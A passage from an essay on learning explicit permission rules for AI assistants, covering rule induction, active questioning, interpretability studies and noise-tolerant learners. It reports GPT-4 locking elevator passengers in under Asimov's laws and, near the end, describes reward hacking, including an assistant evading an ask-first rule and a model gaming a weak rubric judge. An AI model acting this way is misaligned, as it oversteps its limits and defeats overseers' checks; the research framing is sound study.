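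The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the first implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

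The assistant could have the same trouble. Let `flipversible` be true of irreversible actions until the end of this year and of reversible ones from then on. Every verdict so far fits this rule:

`ask_first(A) :- flipversible(A), unrequested(A).`

On 1 January, the assistant would start asking before it archived a message and stop asking before it deleted old files.

One reply is to prefer short rules. A theorem in lecture notes from the University of Washington supports this. With probability 1 − δ, every rule that fits *m* random examples and takes fewer than *b* bits to write has an error of at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. This follows from the earlier formula, since fewer than 2ᵇ rules are that short. But the theorem requires people to fix the language before seeing the examples, and which rules are short depends on the language. `flipversible` has a long definition with a date in it when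 written in ordinary terms, but in a language that had `flipversible` and its opposite as basic words, `irreversible` would need the date. Even in ordinary terms, the shortest rule may be wrong, as `irreversible` alone is when the dictated email is missing from the examples.

Goodman's answer was to prefer predicates that people have a long record of using in successful predictions. Anyone who writes a vocabulary for a rule learner does this without thinking when they leave out `flipversible`. Language models seem to have absorbed a similar preference. In four experiments, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, 2025) found that language models matched the way people learn logical rules at least as well as the best symbolic models of human learning did. Still, preferring natural predicates doesn't help a learner choose between "irreversible" and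 "irreversible and unrequested", because both are natural.

The remaining option is to ask the user about a case on which the surviving rules disagree. A single answer to "Should I check with you before I send an email you dictated?" settles the matter. The user can also answer questions about the future, such as "Will you want the same next January?"

### Choosing which question to ask

A learner that chooses its own questions needs far fewer than 58. The assistant can describe an action with every property except one and ask whether it needs permission. If the answer is yes, the rule doesn't require the missing property. Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, so four questions always identify the right one out of 16, compared with three cases from a teacher who already knows the rule. However, one of the questions is about an action that costs money without reaching anybody else,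 which the user may find hard to imagine.

Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, tested this idea on 112 tasks, such as cropping every person who isn't smiling out of an album of photos. Their system, SmartLabel, began each task with two examples and an average of 1,514 programs that might fit. It then asked for the right output for another photo, or whether a neural network had recognised an object correctly. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the question:

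| Choice of question | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| The one whose least helpful answer eliminates the most programs | 4.9 |
| The one expected to eliminate the most, given the network's confidence | 7.9 |
| Random | 93.9 |

Fewer than five questions were enough partly because each question had about ten possible answers instead of two. SmartLabel could also stop while several programs remained if they all behaved identically. The second method did worse because the neural networks sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence, which made unhelpful questions look promising.

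An ordinary learner can also discard the right program because the network made a mistake. If the detector misses a baseball bat, the correct program for "people holding bats" gives the wrong output. SmartLabel instead keeps a set of possible readings wherever the network's output is uncertain. It found the intended program in 98% of runs, compared with 65% and 58% for two earlier question-asking methods that treated the network's output as correct. All the answers came from a simulated user who never made a mistake, so the figures would probably be lower with real people.

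*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, November 2026) extended the approach to ordinary Python, where infinitely many programs fit any set of examples. A language model proposes programs and supplies a prior, the probability of each program before the questions begin. The algorithm runs the proposed programs on possible inputs, asks about the input expected to be most informative, and stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the probability.

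The method was tested with six small open models on 1,114 functions, with at most 30 examples per function, and compared with an agent in which the model chooses its own questions. Five of the six models were more accurate with the method than with the agent. Starting from one example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 14.8% to 22.9%, and the average number of examples it used fell from 19.5 to 9.0. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 17.0%. Today's leading models would presumably score much higher with either method.

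When Chan and Cotterell picked questions at random instead of choosing informative ones, and kept the rest of the algorithm the same, the final accuracy was about the same but the runs took longer. The main obstacle to accuracy was the prior. For every model, the most probable group of programs was correct far less often than its probability implied. The algorithm therefore often stopped early with a wrong program to which it had assigned a high probability.

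### Who pays for the saving

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a well-chosen vocabulary reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose nobody had picked out the four relevant predicates, and the assistant had to consider every combination of 100. There would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and the guarantee would need 724 random examples instead of 58. By this estimate, the person who chose the four predicates reduced the number of examples needed by 666 before the user judged any actions.

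A language model likewise needs fewer examples when its prior favours the right program. Since the number of Python programs is infinite, Chan and Cotterell replace ln|H| in the formula with ln(1/p), where *p* is the program's prior probability. With the same ε and δ as before, a program with a prior of one half needs 37 examples, one with a prior of 1 in 16 needs 58, and one with a prior of one in a million needs 169.

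Language models get such expectations from pretraining, which Griffiths and colleagues put at trillions of words, compared with an estimated 10 to 100 million for a human learner. They argue that a learner needs more data if its inductive biases (tendencies to favour some solutions over others) are weaker or less suitable, and that pretraining can supply suitable ones. So a model that learns a user's preference from five examples is efficient only if we don't count its pretraining data.

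It can still be worthwhile for the user. A company pretrains a model once and millions of people benefit, and one good vocabulary for office work could serve many offices. But the benefit disappears for a preference that the vocabulary's author didn't anticipate and the training data doesn't cover, and this may be the kind of preference a user most needs to teach.

### Rule learners and neural learners compared

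If prior knowledge accounts for most of the saving, a neural learner with enough of it should do as well as a symbolic one. *ALBI* (2026), the most recent comparison, supports this. It gave three leading language models the same kind of task as Popper, the ILP system that learns from failed rules. The prompts contained the background knowledge, the examples and the language bias, and a checker returned any errors. All three models and Popper solved all 30 tasks. The models needed 1.4 to 1.7 attempts on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but Popper took 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 for the fastest model. Because every system solved every task, the test can't show which would do best with fewer examples. The models may also have been trained on similar puzzles.

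Another question is whether writing a rule helps when the learner is a language model either way. Hyk and Saisubramanian report figures that bear on this, although their main subject was CLIPR, the method that asks users questions. They gave language models 10 or 11 example requests, with or without the user's preferred actions. One method, TidyBot, first summarised the labelled examples as rules. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred action, averaged over the language models:

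| Task | No examples | Labelled examples in the prompt | Labelled examples summarised as rules | CLIPR's questions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | 50.3% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 38.1% | 35.5% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 67.1% |

Summarising the examples as rules made no consistent difference, and the gaps between those two columns are small compared with the variation between models. On the fetching task, labelled examples barely helped in either form. The simulated user had a ranking for each of ten kinds of object, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite, and 11 choices are too few to reveal them all. CLIPR could learn a whole ranking from one answer to a question like "Which sodas do you like best?", which probably explains much of its lead. It also received feedback on its later decisions, so it had more information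 overall.

Neural networks that start without suitable knowledge need many more examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, compared learners on 56 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic learner to perform as well. They then trained a network on many other simple languages before the test, so that it could practise learning from small samples. This network needed almost as few examples as the symbolic learner and was far faster, since the symbolic learner took between a minute and a week per language. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same technique to learning concepts, using practice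 tasks drawn from a symbolic model.

McCoy and Griffiths concluded that the practice had given the network the symbolic learner's preference for simple rules. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) calls this premature and argues that the network acquired useful mechanisms instead. The dispute matters for predicting how such a network will handle an unfamiliar kind of rule, but on either account the practice reduced the number of examples the network needed.

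Older comparisons mostly favoured rule learners. On tasks that combine image recognition with arithmetic or logic, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022) found its rule learner slower but more accurate than neural methods. Silver and colleagues used tests designed for grids to learn programs for grid games from a small fraction of the data that neural policies needed.

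People's tastes are a harder case, because nobody knows the right vocabulary in advance. In the recipe study, ILASP did about five points worse than the networks when it learned directly from people's choices. But it also had a coarser list of ingredients, so part of the difference may come from the vocabulary rather than the learning method.

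## Whether people can check the rules

Advocates of learned rules also promise that people can inspect them. Papers usually express this by calling the rules "interpretable", a word that can mean at least four things:

- A person can read the rule, in the sense of understanding each word or symbol in it.
- A person can predict what the rule will decide in a given case.
- A person can find the rule's faults, such as cases where it gives a verdict nobody wants.
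- The system actually follows the rule.

People can read a rule without being able to predict how an AI will apply it. Anyone can read Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm people or let them come to harm by doing nothing. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave Asimov's laws to GPT-4 and had it play a robot that operates an elevator. When two passengers who seemed unaware of a virus lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe, which few readers of the law would have predicted.

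People can also predict a rule's verdicts without noticing its faults. Anyone can apply GenEth's driving principle to two actions by comparing a few numbers, but Anderson and Anderson summarised it without mentioning that it can rank each of two actions above the other.

Finally, a reader can find a fault in a rule that the system doesn't follow. Correcting the warehouse rule that seems to ignore which way the robot is facing wouldn't change the robots' behaviour, because their networks choose their moves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* argues for measuring how well rules match an agent's behaviour, partly because user studies give inconsistent results across groups of users. But rules that match the behaviour perfectly could still be impossible for readers to understand.

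Predicting a system's decisions and stating its rule are separate skills. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested both in 200 people, who saw explanations of an AI's decisions. Only 37 correctly named the pattern behind them. As a group, people who could name the pattern also predicted well, but individuals could often do one without the other.

### Judging rules for a game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can find faults. They used signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can include measurements and time limits. Each of 62 participants saw starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with rules that limited what the blue team could do. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants had three possible answers:

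- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them.
- The rules are invalid, because blue can obey them and still lose.

Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for more correct answers. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would average 50%.

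Participants were biased towards approving the rules. They were usually right when the rules were valid but usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one shows only that blue can win under the rules, but a safety check must rule out every way for blue to lose.

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Greater familiarity was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful.

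The researchers presented the rules as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the study can't rule out a small benefit. The English version contained no unfamiliar symbols, so symbols can't be the only reason the rules were hard to check.

Participants had to consider every route across the grid as well as understand a rule. They were also new to the task, and an engineer who knew the system well might do better. But anyone who approves safety rules for an agent similarly has to work out whether the rules allow anything unacceptable.

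Siu and colleagues also surveyed papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formal rules, and none had tested this on anyone except the authors. Twenty-two cited no social science to support the claim, and the other three cited some but didn't incorporate it into their methods.

Some more recent studies ask people what they think of the rules. Practitioners rated the agent safety rules that Ma and colleagues learned as far more interpretable and trustworthy than neural classifiers. However, the experts in the capture-the-flag study were overconfident, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence that people can find faults in the rules.

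Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which accuracy fell as the task got harder. Students on a formal methods course answered questions about specifications in the language Z. They were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

### Whether people learn from learned rules

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a practical test of interpretability in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, Michie's weak learner improves with data, and his strong learner also states in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

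Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, ran the first experiment of this kind. They invented a chemistry problem in which the hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent", and tested 43 students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. One group of 22 first tried to work out the concept from labelled examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. After reading rules that an ILP system had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

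Practice on the first test doesn't explain most of this gain, because a second group that read the rules straight away averaged 4.33. But five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone should give about 2.5 points. The score of 1.76 suggests that many participants left questions unanswered, and part of the gain may come from participants being more willing to answer.

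In a separate experiment, 78 students read programs that defined family relations under meaningless names. Students who recognised the relation scored higher. For the recursive definition of "ancestor", the 32 who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Adding an invented predicate for "parent" shortened the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but any benefit was slight and appeared only in the hardest version of the task. A shorter program is therefore not necessarily easier to understand, especially if its new predicates lack helpful names.

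Learned rules can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. Half of the 58 online participants only practised, while the others also saw explanations based on rules that an ILP system had learned. The rule for winning in two moves was to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third space is empty.

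| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No detectable difference |
| Win in two moves | Better than practising alone |
| Win in three moves | Worse than before the explanations |

The researchers conclude that a rule helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to take in and that applying it is easier than working out the answer without it. The one-move rule saved no effort, and the three-move rule had seven clauses when written out in full, of which online participants could seldom describe more than two. These results fit the idea of a window, but they come from one small game, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Teaching the simpler parts first may help with longer rules, since *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood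 concepts better when simpler ones came first.

Explaining a learned program in plain English doesn't guarantee that people will learn from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 144 people learned to choose the test that best narrows down the location of a fault in an electrical circuit. An ILP system had learned the strategy, and language models explained it in English. Forty participants learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks.

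Language models used as judges had rated the generated explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier, successful experiments. They gave higher ratings for detail and did not lower them for length. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who started well, the experts' short explanations improved performance on circuits, but the generated ones did not. Newer models may write better explanations, but a high rating from another model is poor evidence that people will understand them.

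In all these experiments, people had to apply a correct rule or strategy, and never had to find out whether a rule was wrong. The results are therefore compatible with those of Siu and colleagues, because someone can apply a short rule correctly to one case without thinking of another case where it fails.

### A check by computer

A computer can search for that case if the rule is explicit. Suppose the office assistant has these four rules:

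`ask_first(A) :- irreversible(A), unrequested(A), not standing_permission(A).`

`ask_first(A) :- costs_money(A).`

`go_ahead(A) :- not irreversible(A).`

`go_ahead(A) :- standing_permission(A).`

Each rule looks reasonable. The four predicates can each be true or false, which gives 16 kinds of action, and a program can apply the rules to all of them:

| Verdict | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
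| Ask first | 3 | Deleting old files |
| Go ahead | 6 | Archiving a message |
| Both | 6 | Booking a refundable taxi |
| Neither | 1 | Sending an email the user dictated |

The rules contradict each other on six kinds of action and say nothing about one. To repair them, a developer can add `not costs_money(A)` to both `go_ahead` rules and write one more:

`go_ahead(A) :- not unrequested(A), not costs_money(A).`

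When the program runs again, every kind of action gets exactly one verdict. Comparing the two runs shows everything the edit changed. The six contradictions became "ask first", the gap became "go ahead", and the other nine verdicts stayed the same.

The same method can prove that a property holds. The assistant now always asks before spending money, because all eight kinds of action that cost money get the verdict "ask first". It doesn't always ask before doing something irreversible and unrequested, so the program would return a counterexample, such as deleting spam with standing permission. The user wanted this exception. A person still has to choose which properties to check and decide whether a counterexample is a fault.

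Ma and colleagues used at most 24 predicates in any one domain, which would give about 16.8 million combinations, still few enough for a computer to test. Checking a property that depends on a sequence of actions also requires a model of the surroundings, as the proof about Pong did. The capture-the-flag game was completely specified, so a program could have searched for the losing plans that participants missed.

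None of these checks verifies the facts, so the assistant may still take an irreversible action that nobody has recorded as irreversible.

### Tracing and editing

A program can report which clause of a logical rule produced a verdict. GenEth also links each clause to training cases, so a user can trace a decision back to ethicists' judgments. For example, the clause about preventing collisions links to a case in which a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

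However, a link doesn't mean that the case requires the clause. In the hay case, taking over from the driver also prevents serious harm to people, so the harm clause covers it too. Someone could delete the collision clause without changing the verdict on any of the six training cases.

The deletion would still change other verdicts. Suppose taking over is one point better at preventing a collision, two points worse for the driver's autonomy and otherwise no different. The two options tie under the full principle, but without the collision clause the driver stays in control. Testing an edit only on the original cases would miss this change.

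Ma and colleagues' system, AutoSpec, repairs a rule set through small edits, alone or in combination. It can add or remove a condition, add an exception, or add a separate rule. For each mistake, it records which rule fired and which predicate failed, and this record indicates where to make the repair.

In one AutoSpec illustration, a rule flags every network call it detects, including those in nine harmless scripts that install software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers, the programs that do the installing. The rule also misses a script that sends login details to an outside server, because the predicate for network calls doesn't detect the method the script uses. AutoSpec adds a second rule, about reading login details and contacting outside servers, to catch this script.

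AutoSpec tests each proposed revision on all its labelled sessions and keeps the best one only if the overall score improves. This doesn't guarantee better results on new sessions. A version that chose predicates without ILP followed the same procedure, but its F1 score on new sessions of code execution was 0.48, compared with 0.70 for the experts' original rules. Developers therefore benefit from going through all combinations of predicates to see which verdicts an edit changes, and from using labelled sessions not used for learning to help show whether those changes are right.

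### What survives in plain language

Most of these checks become weaker when the rules are principles in plain language:

| Check | Logical rules | Plain-language principles |
|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictions and gaps | Can cover every combination of predicates | Can cover only sampled cases, usually with a model as judge |
| Proving a property | Possible | Possible only for a translation into logic |
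| Tracing a verdict to a rule | Exact | Exact if principles vote, but a model's stated reason may be wrong |
| Tracing a rule to its source cases | Possible if the learner keeps records | Possible if the learner keeps records |
| Testing an edit | Can list every changed verdict | Can retest stored cases, preferably several times |

Sampling can still reveal many problems. He et al. adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

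This figure looks worse than it is, because five models rarely all agree. If each model independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations. But two rules produced disagreement in over 85% of conversations. Under the same assumption, each model would have to depart from the usual reading about a third of the time to produce that much disagreement. One of these two rules requires answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

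He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from law. First, they told all the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. This reduced disagreement, but the instructions that worked differed from rule to rule. Second, they rewrote a rule repeatedly until a model applying 12 different methods of interpretation reached more consistent verdicts. Both remedies make verdicts more predictable, but the models could still agree on a reading that the rule's author never intended.

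Translating a principle into logic allows proofs, but the translation can introduce mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who had studied or worked with temporal logic made many mistakes translating English into formulas, and did better translating formulas into English. A developer who chose the loosest of the three translations of "never delete a folder before backing it up" could correctly prove that an agent obeys that formula, even though the agent could still delete every folder without a backup.

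## Where learned rules fail

Critics often use "brittle" to describe two different problems with learned rules. A rule is brittle if a small change in the input or the examples changes its verdict badly, as when one example mislabelled by a mistaken click leads an assistant to delete files without asking. The other problem is limited expressiveness, which means that no rule in the learner's language captures what people want. More examples can offset a mislabelled one, but they can't give the language a term it lacks.

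### One mistaken verdict

The office assistant learned from six verdicts to ask before anything irreversible and unrequested. Suppose the user had got one of the six wrong, and the learner could still use only a single rule without negation. For four of the six possible mistakes, no rule fits, so the user at least finds out that something is wrong. For the other two, exactly one rule fits, and it is the wrong one:

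| Mistaken verdict | Conditions of the only rule that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Go ahead" for deleting old files | `irreversible`, `external`, `unrequested` | The assistant deletes old files without asking |
| "Ask first" for the dictated email | `irreversible` | The assistant asks before sending any dictated email |

A more flexible language hides more mistakes. Suppose the user marks the archived message "ask first" by accident, and the learner may use two rules and negation. The shortest program that fits all six verdicts then contains the original rule and this one:

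`ask_first(A) :- not external(A).`

The assistant would now ask before every action that reaches nobody else, even renaming a file when the user has just asked it to. Wahlig (2021) points out in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* that the original Popper overfits in this way whenever a label is wrong, because it returns only programs that fit every example.

Error-tolerant learners such as ILASP trade misfits against program length. MaxSynth, a successor to Popper by Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, minimises

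cost = size of the program + positive examples missed + negative examples covered

The size counts every head and every condition, so the right `ask_first` rule has size 3. Suppose the user has judged ten actions of each of the six kinds and misjudged one archived message. Adding size and errors gives the right rule 3 + 1 = 4, `irreversible` alone 2 + 11 = 13, and a program that never asks 31. The right rule still has the lowest total, so the mistake does no harm.

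With only the original six verdicts, all correct, the method can't single out a rule. The right rule, `irreversible` alone (2 + 1) and never asking all have a penalty of 3.

Hocquette and colleagues changed some of the training labels at random and measured accuracy on new cases. Scores near 50% are about what guessing would give:

| Task | System | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
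| Coin game | MaxSynth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin game | Popper | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| Second Zendo puzzle (guess the secret rule) | MaxSynth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second Zendo puzzle | Popper | 100% | 64% | 58% |
| Minimal decay game | MaxSynth | 75% | 65% | 58% |
| Minimal decay game | Popper | 100% | 76% | 68% |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on four. Tolerating noise can reduce accuracy, as it did in the minimal decay game. Popper found a program of size 11 that classified every new case correctly. MaxSynth chose one of size 5 that dismissed two correct training examples as noise, because its size plus its errors came to 7, which is less than 11. The assistant's exception for spam could be lost in the same way. If the exception adds one condition, it adds as much to this total as getting one spam verdict wrong,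 so including it lowers the total only once the user has given at least two such verdicts.

The best way to weigh a rule's errors against its length depends on how many examples there are. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) compared seven cost functions on over 1,000 tasks. Minimising errors first and using length only to break ties gave an average accuracy of 87%, against 83% for minimising the sum of errors and length. Minimising the sum did best with more than 100 positive examples, but with fewer than ten it did significantly worse than every alternative, and on a satellite task with nine it learned no rule.

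With fewer than 100 positive examples, the most accurate approach was to miss as few positives as possible and only then avoid false alarms. This order suits an assistant whose positive examples are cases where it should ask first, since it makes unnecessary questions more likely than unapproved deletions. But the approach did badly on noisy data, because the learner broadened the rule to cover examples wrongly labelled positive.

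Another option is to penalise a rule for covering too much. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) penalises a rule more the less probable the observed cases would be if the rule were right. Suppose a person has judged three of ten possible cases and labelled all three positive. If a rule covers four cases, the chance of drawing those three from the four is 1 in 4. If a rule covers all ten, the chance is 1 in 120, so this penalty favours the narrower rule. MaxSynth's formula has no such term, and with only positive examples it favours the rule that everything is positive. Sharma and colleagues' method was more accurate than MaxSynth at every training size they tried, by about 7 percentage points with a single example, and handled wrong labels about equally well.

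A neural reward model trained on many comparisons can also average out scattered mistakes, but it learns consistent ones, as Gaebler and colleagues found with stereotyped job recommendations. A rule learner can show the user any verdicts it treated as mistakes, which a reward model can't easily do.

### A predicate nobody supplied

Suppose the user asks the assistant to delete two folders, one with the user's old drafts and the other with a colleague's only copy of a report. The user would like a warning about the second. But the assistant's four predicates have the same values for both deletions: each is irreversible, requested, free of charge and not external, since nothing is sent to anyone. Any rule built from these predicates therefore gives the same verdict for both folders.

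If the user has judged both deletions, a program can find the problem by looking for identical descriptions with different verdicts. Developers should run this check before they use an error-tolerant learner, which would treat one of the two verdicts as a mistake. If the user has judged only the deletion of the drafts, the gap stays hidden until the assistant deletes the report.

Predicate invention can only recombine information the learner already has. If the background knowledge records who created each file, a learner could define:

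`new_1(A) :- deletes(A,F), created_by(F,P), not is_user(P).`

Asking the user can bring in new information. The user knows why the folders differ, but has to put the reason into words, and somebody then has to decide whether the new predicate applies to each case already judged.

In *ADVENT* (2026), a language model proposes missing predicates based on the data, and a logic program runs each one on some of the examples to check whether it generalises as intended. In early trials, the model often broke the rules of the logic language or proposed predicates that were too specific. For the two folders, it might suggest `belongs_to_colleague`, but `name_starts_with_R` could separate them just as well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes predicate invention by language models as a research programme rather than a finished result, and notes that a formal check can't show that a new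 predicate matches anything real.

The most promising approach combines these methods. A program finds the conflicting pair, a language model suggests several differences between the two cases, and the user picks the one that matters. This takes the user much less effort than inventing a predicate from scratch, and the rule is still based on the user's reason for treating the cases differently.

A neural reward model is less exposed to this failure because it takes the whole request as input. If the request names the colleague, the model may learn to use that name without anyone defining ownership. If it doesn't, the reward model fails too, and nobody can look up whether it takes ownership into account.

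### The right rule with the wrong facts

The assistant can also have the right rule and misjudge the action. Suppose a language model judges each property correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. An action that needs permission is both irreversible and unrequested, so the assistant asks only if the model recognises both properties. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Longer rules miss more:

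| Conditions in the rule | Actions missed at 95% accuracy | Actions missed at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |

If a rule has two conditions and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, the chance of catching all of 20 dangerous actions is 13%. Extra conditions reduce false alarms because the model must judge them all true before the assistant asks the user. For a safety rule, that reduction is usually not worth the additional misses. Adding a separate rule can cause more false alarms, but it reduces misses by giving the assistant another chance to notice the danger.

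Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reliably language models judge whether answers meet written criteria. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer, and compared each model's judgements with the majority view of three stronger models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% in medicine and 68% in science. Newer models probably do better, but even GPT-5 would match the majority on all ten criteria of a medical rubric less than half the time if its errors were independent.

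One remedy is to break a difficult judgement into simpler ones. Borys and Stepanova note that models that interpret images can be unreliable at judging a complex predicate such as `jug_filled`. They suggest defining it by a rule over simpler predicates and carrying the confidence in each one through to the conclusion. Their experiment took the facts as given, so it didn't test this. The approach also helps only if the simpler judgements are much more reliable. If a model judges `jug_filled` correctly 85% of the time, and the definition needs three independent judgements to be right, each must be right about 95% of the time to match that.

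The office assistant can act on doubt more easily. If a lost folder is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that an action needs permission is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. This works only if the probabilities are roughly accurate, and a model that is confidently wrong will still act without asking.

An assistant with explicit rules can misread an action, for example by treating a permanent deletion as reversible. If it logs the facts it used, the user can find the error and correct that fact without changing the rule. A reward model can make the same mistake, but it returns only a score, so the user can't see which fact was wrong.

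### Vehicles in the park

Better perception wouldn't settle every disagreement about whether a condition holds. Mahmoud and colleagues' three stronger models agreed with medical and scientific experts only about as much as such experts usually agree with each other. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about what the words in the condition mean.

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished a core of settled cases from a "penumbra" of debatable ones, where the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park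 as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out.

"Harm" and "reasonable" are more open-ended than "vehicle", so critics conclude that explicit rules can't capture them. Part of the answer is that rules can have exceptions:

`forbidden(X) :- vehicle(X), not ambulance_on_call(X), not war_memorial(X).`

This deals with Fuller's truck, but nobody can list every exception in advance. A rule can also leave doubtful cases to a person:

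`ask_keeper(X) :- not clearly_vehicle(X), not clearly_not_vehicle(X).`

If `forbidden` requires `clearly_vehicle`, the program can leave the decision about roller skates to the park keeper, and each answer can become a new example. Similarly, an assistant could refuse what is clearly harmful, do what is clearly harmless and ask about the rest. Deferral answers much of the objection, because a rule can be useful without settling every case. But it takes the person's time, and it fails if a model confidently classifies a child's toy car as a vehicle, because the keeper is never asked.

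Developers can sometimes replace an open-ended word with a test. When Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into scored items, they required each item to describe a single behaviour that a grader could judge from the available information, so they scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately. A single answer isn't enough to identify sycophancy, because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. Their grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same request without that opinion, and checks whether the substance changes. This test is far more precise than "don't be sycophantic", but it would miss a model that flatters everyone equally.

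Debatable cases are a problem for reward models as well as for explicit rules. A reward model gives every case a score, and unless developers add some measure of uncertainty, they can't tell from the score whether a case is debatable or settled.

### Meeting only the letter of the rule

Precise conditions create a new problem when developers train a system to satisfy them. Suppose they reward the assistant for freeing disk space and penalise it for breaking the `ask_first` rule. It could learn to move files into a folder that another program empties every night. Because moving a file is reversible, the rule doesn't require the assistant to ask, even though the files will be deleted overnight. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the result people wanted gets worse.

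The best recent evidence comes from the main experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge marked which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained one version with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

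To detect gaming, the researchers measured how often three stronger models all disagreed with the training judge when it began to credit a criterion. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains.

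In the most common type, which made up 33% of 53,447 such false credits, the criterion required two things but the answer contained only one. A logical rule checks each condition separately, so splitting compound criteria might prevent some of these errors, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. In other cases, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a similar fault called vacuous credit, in which a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

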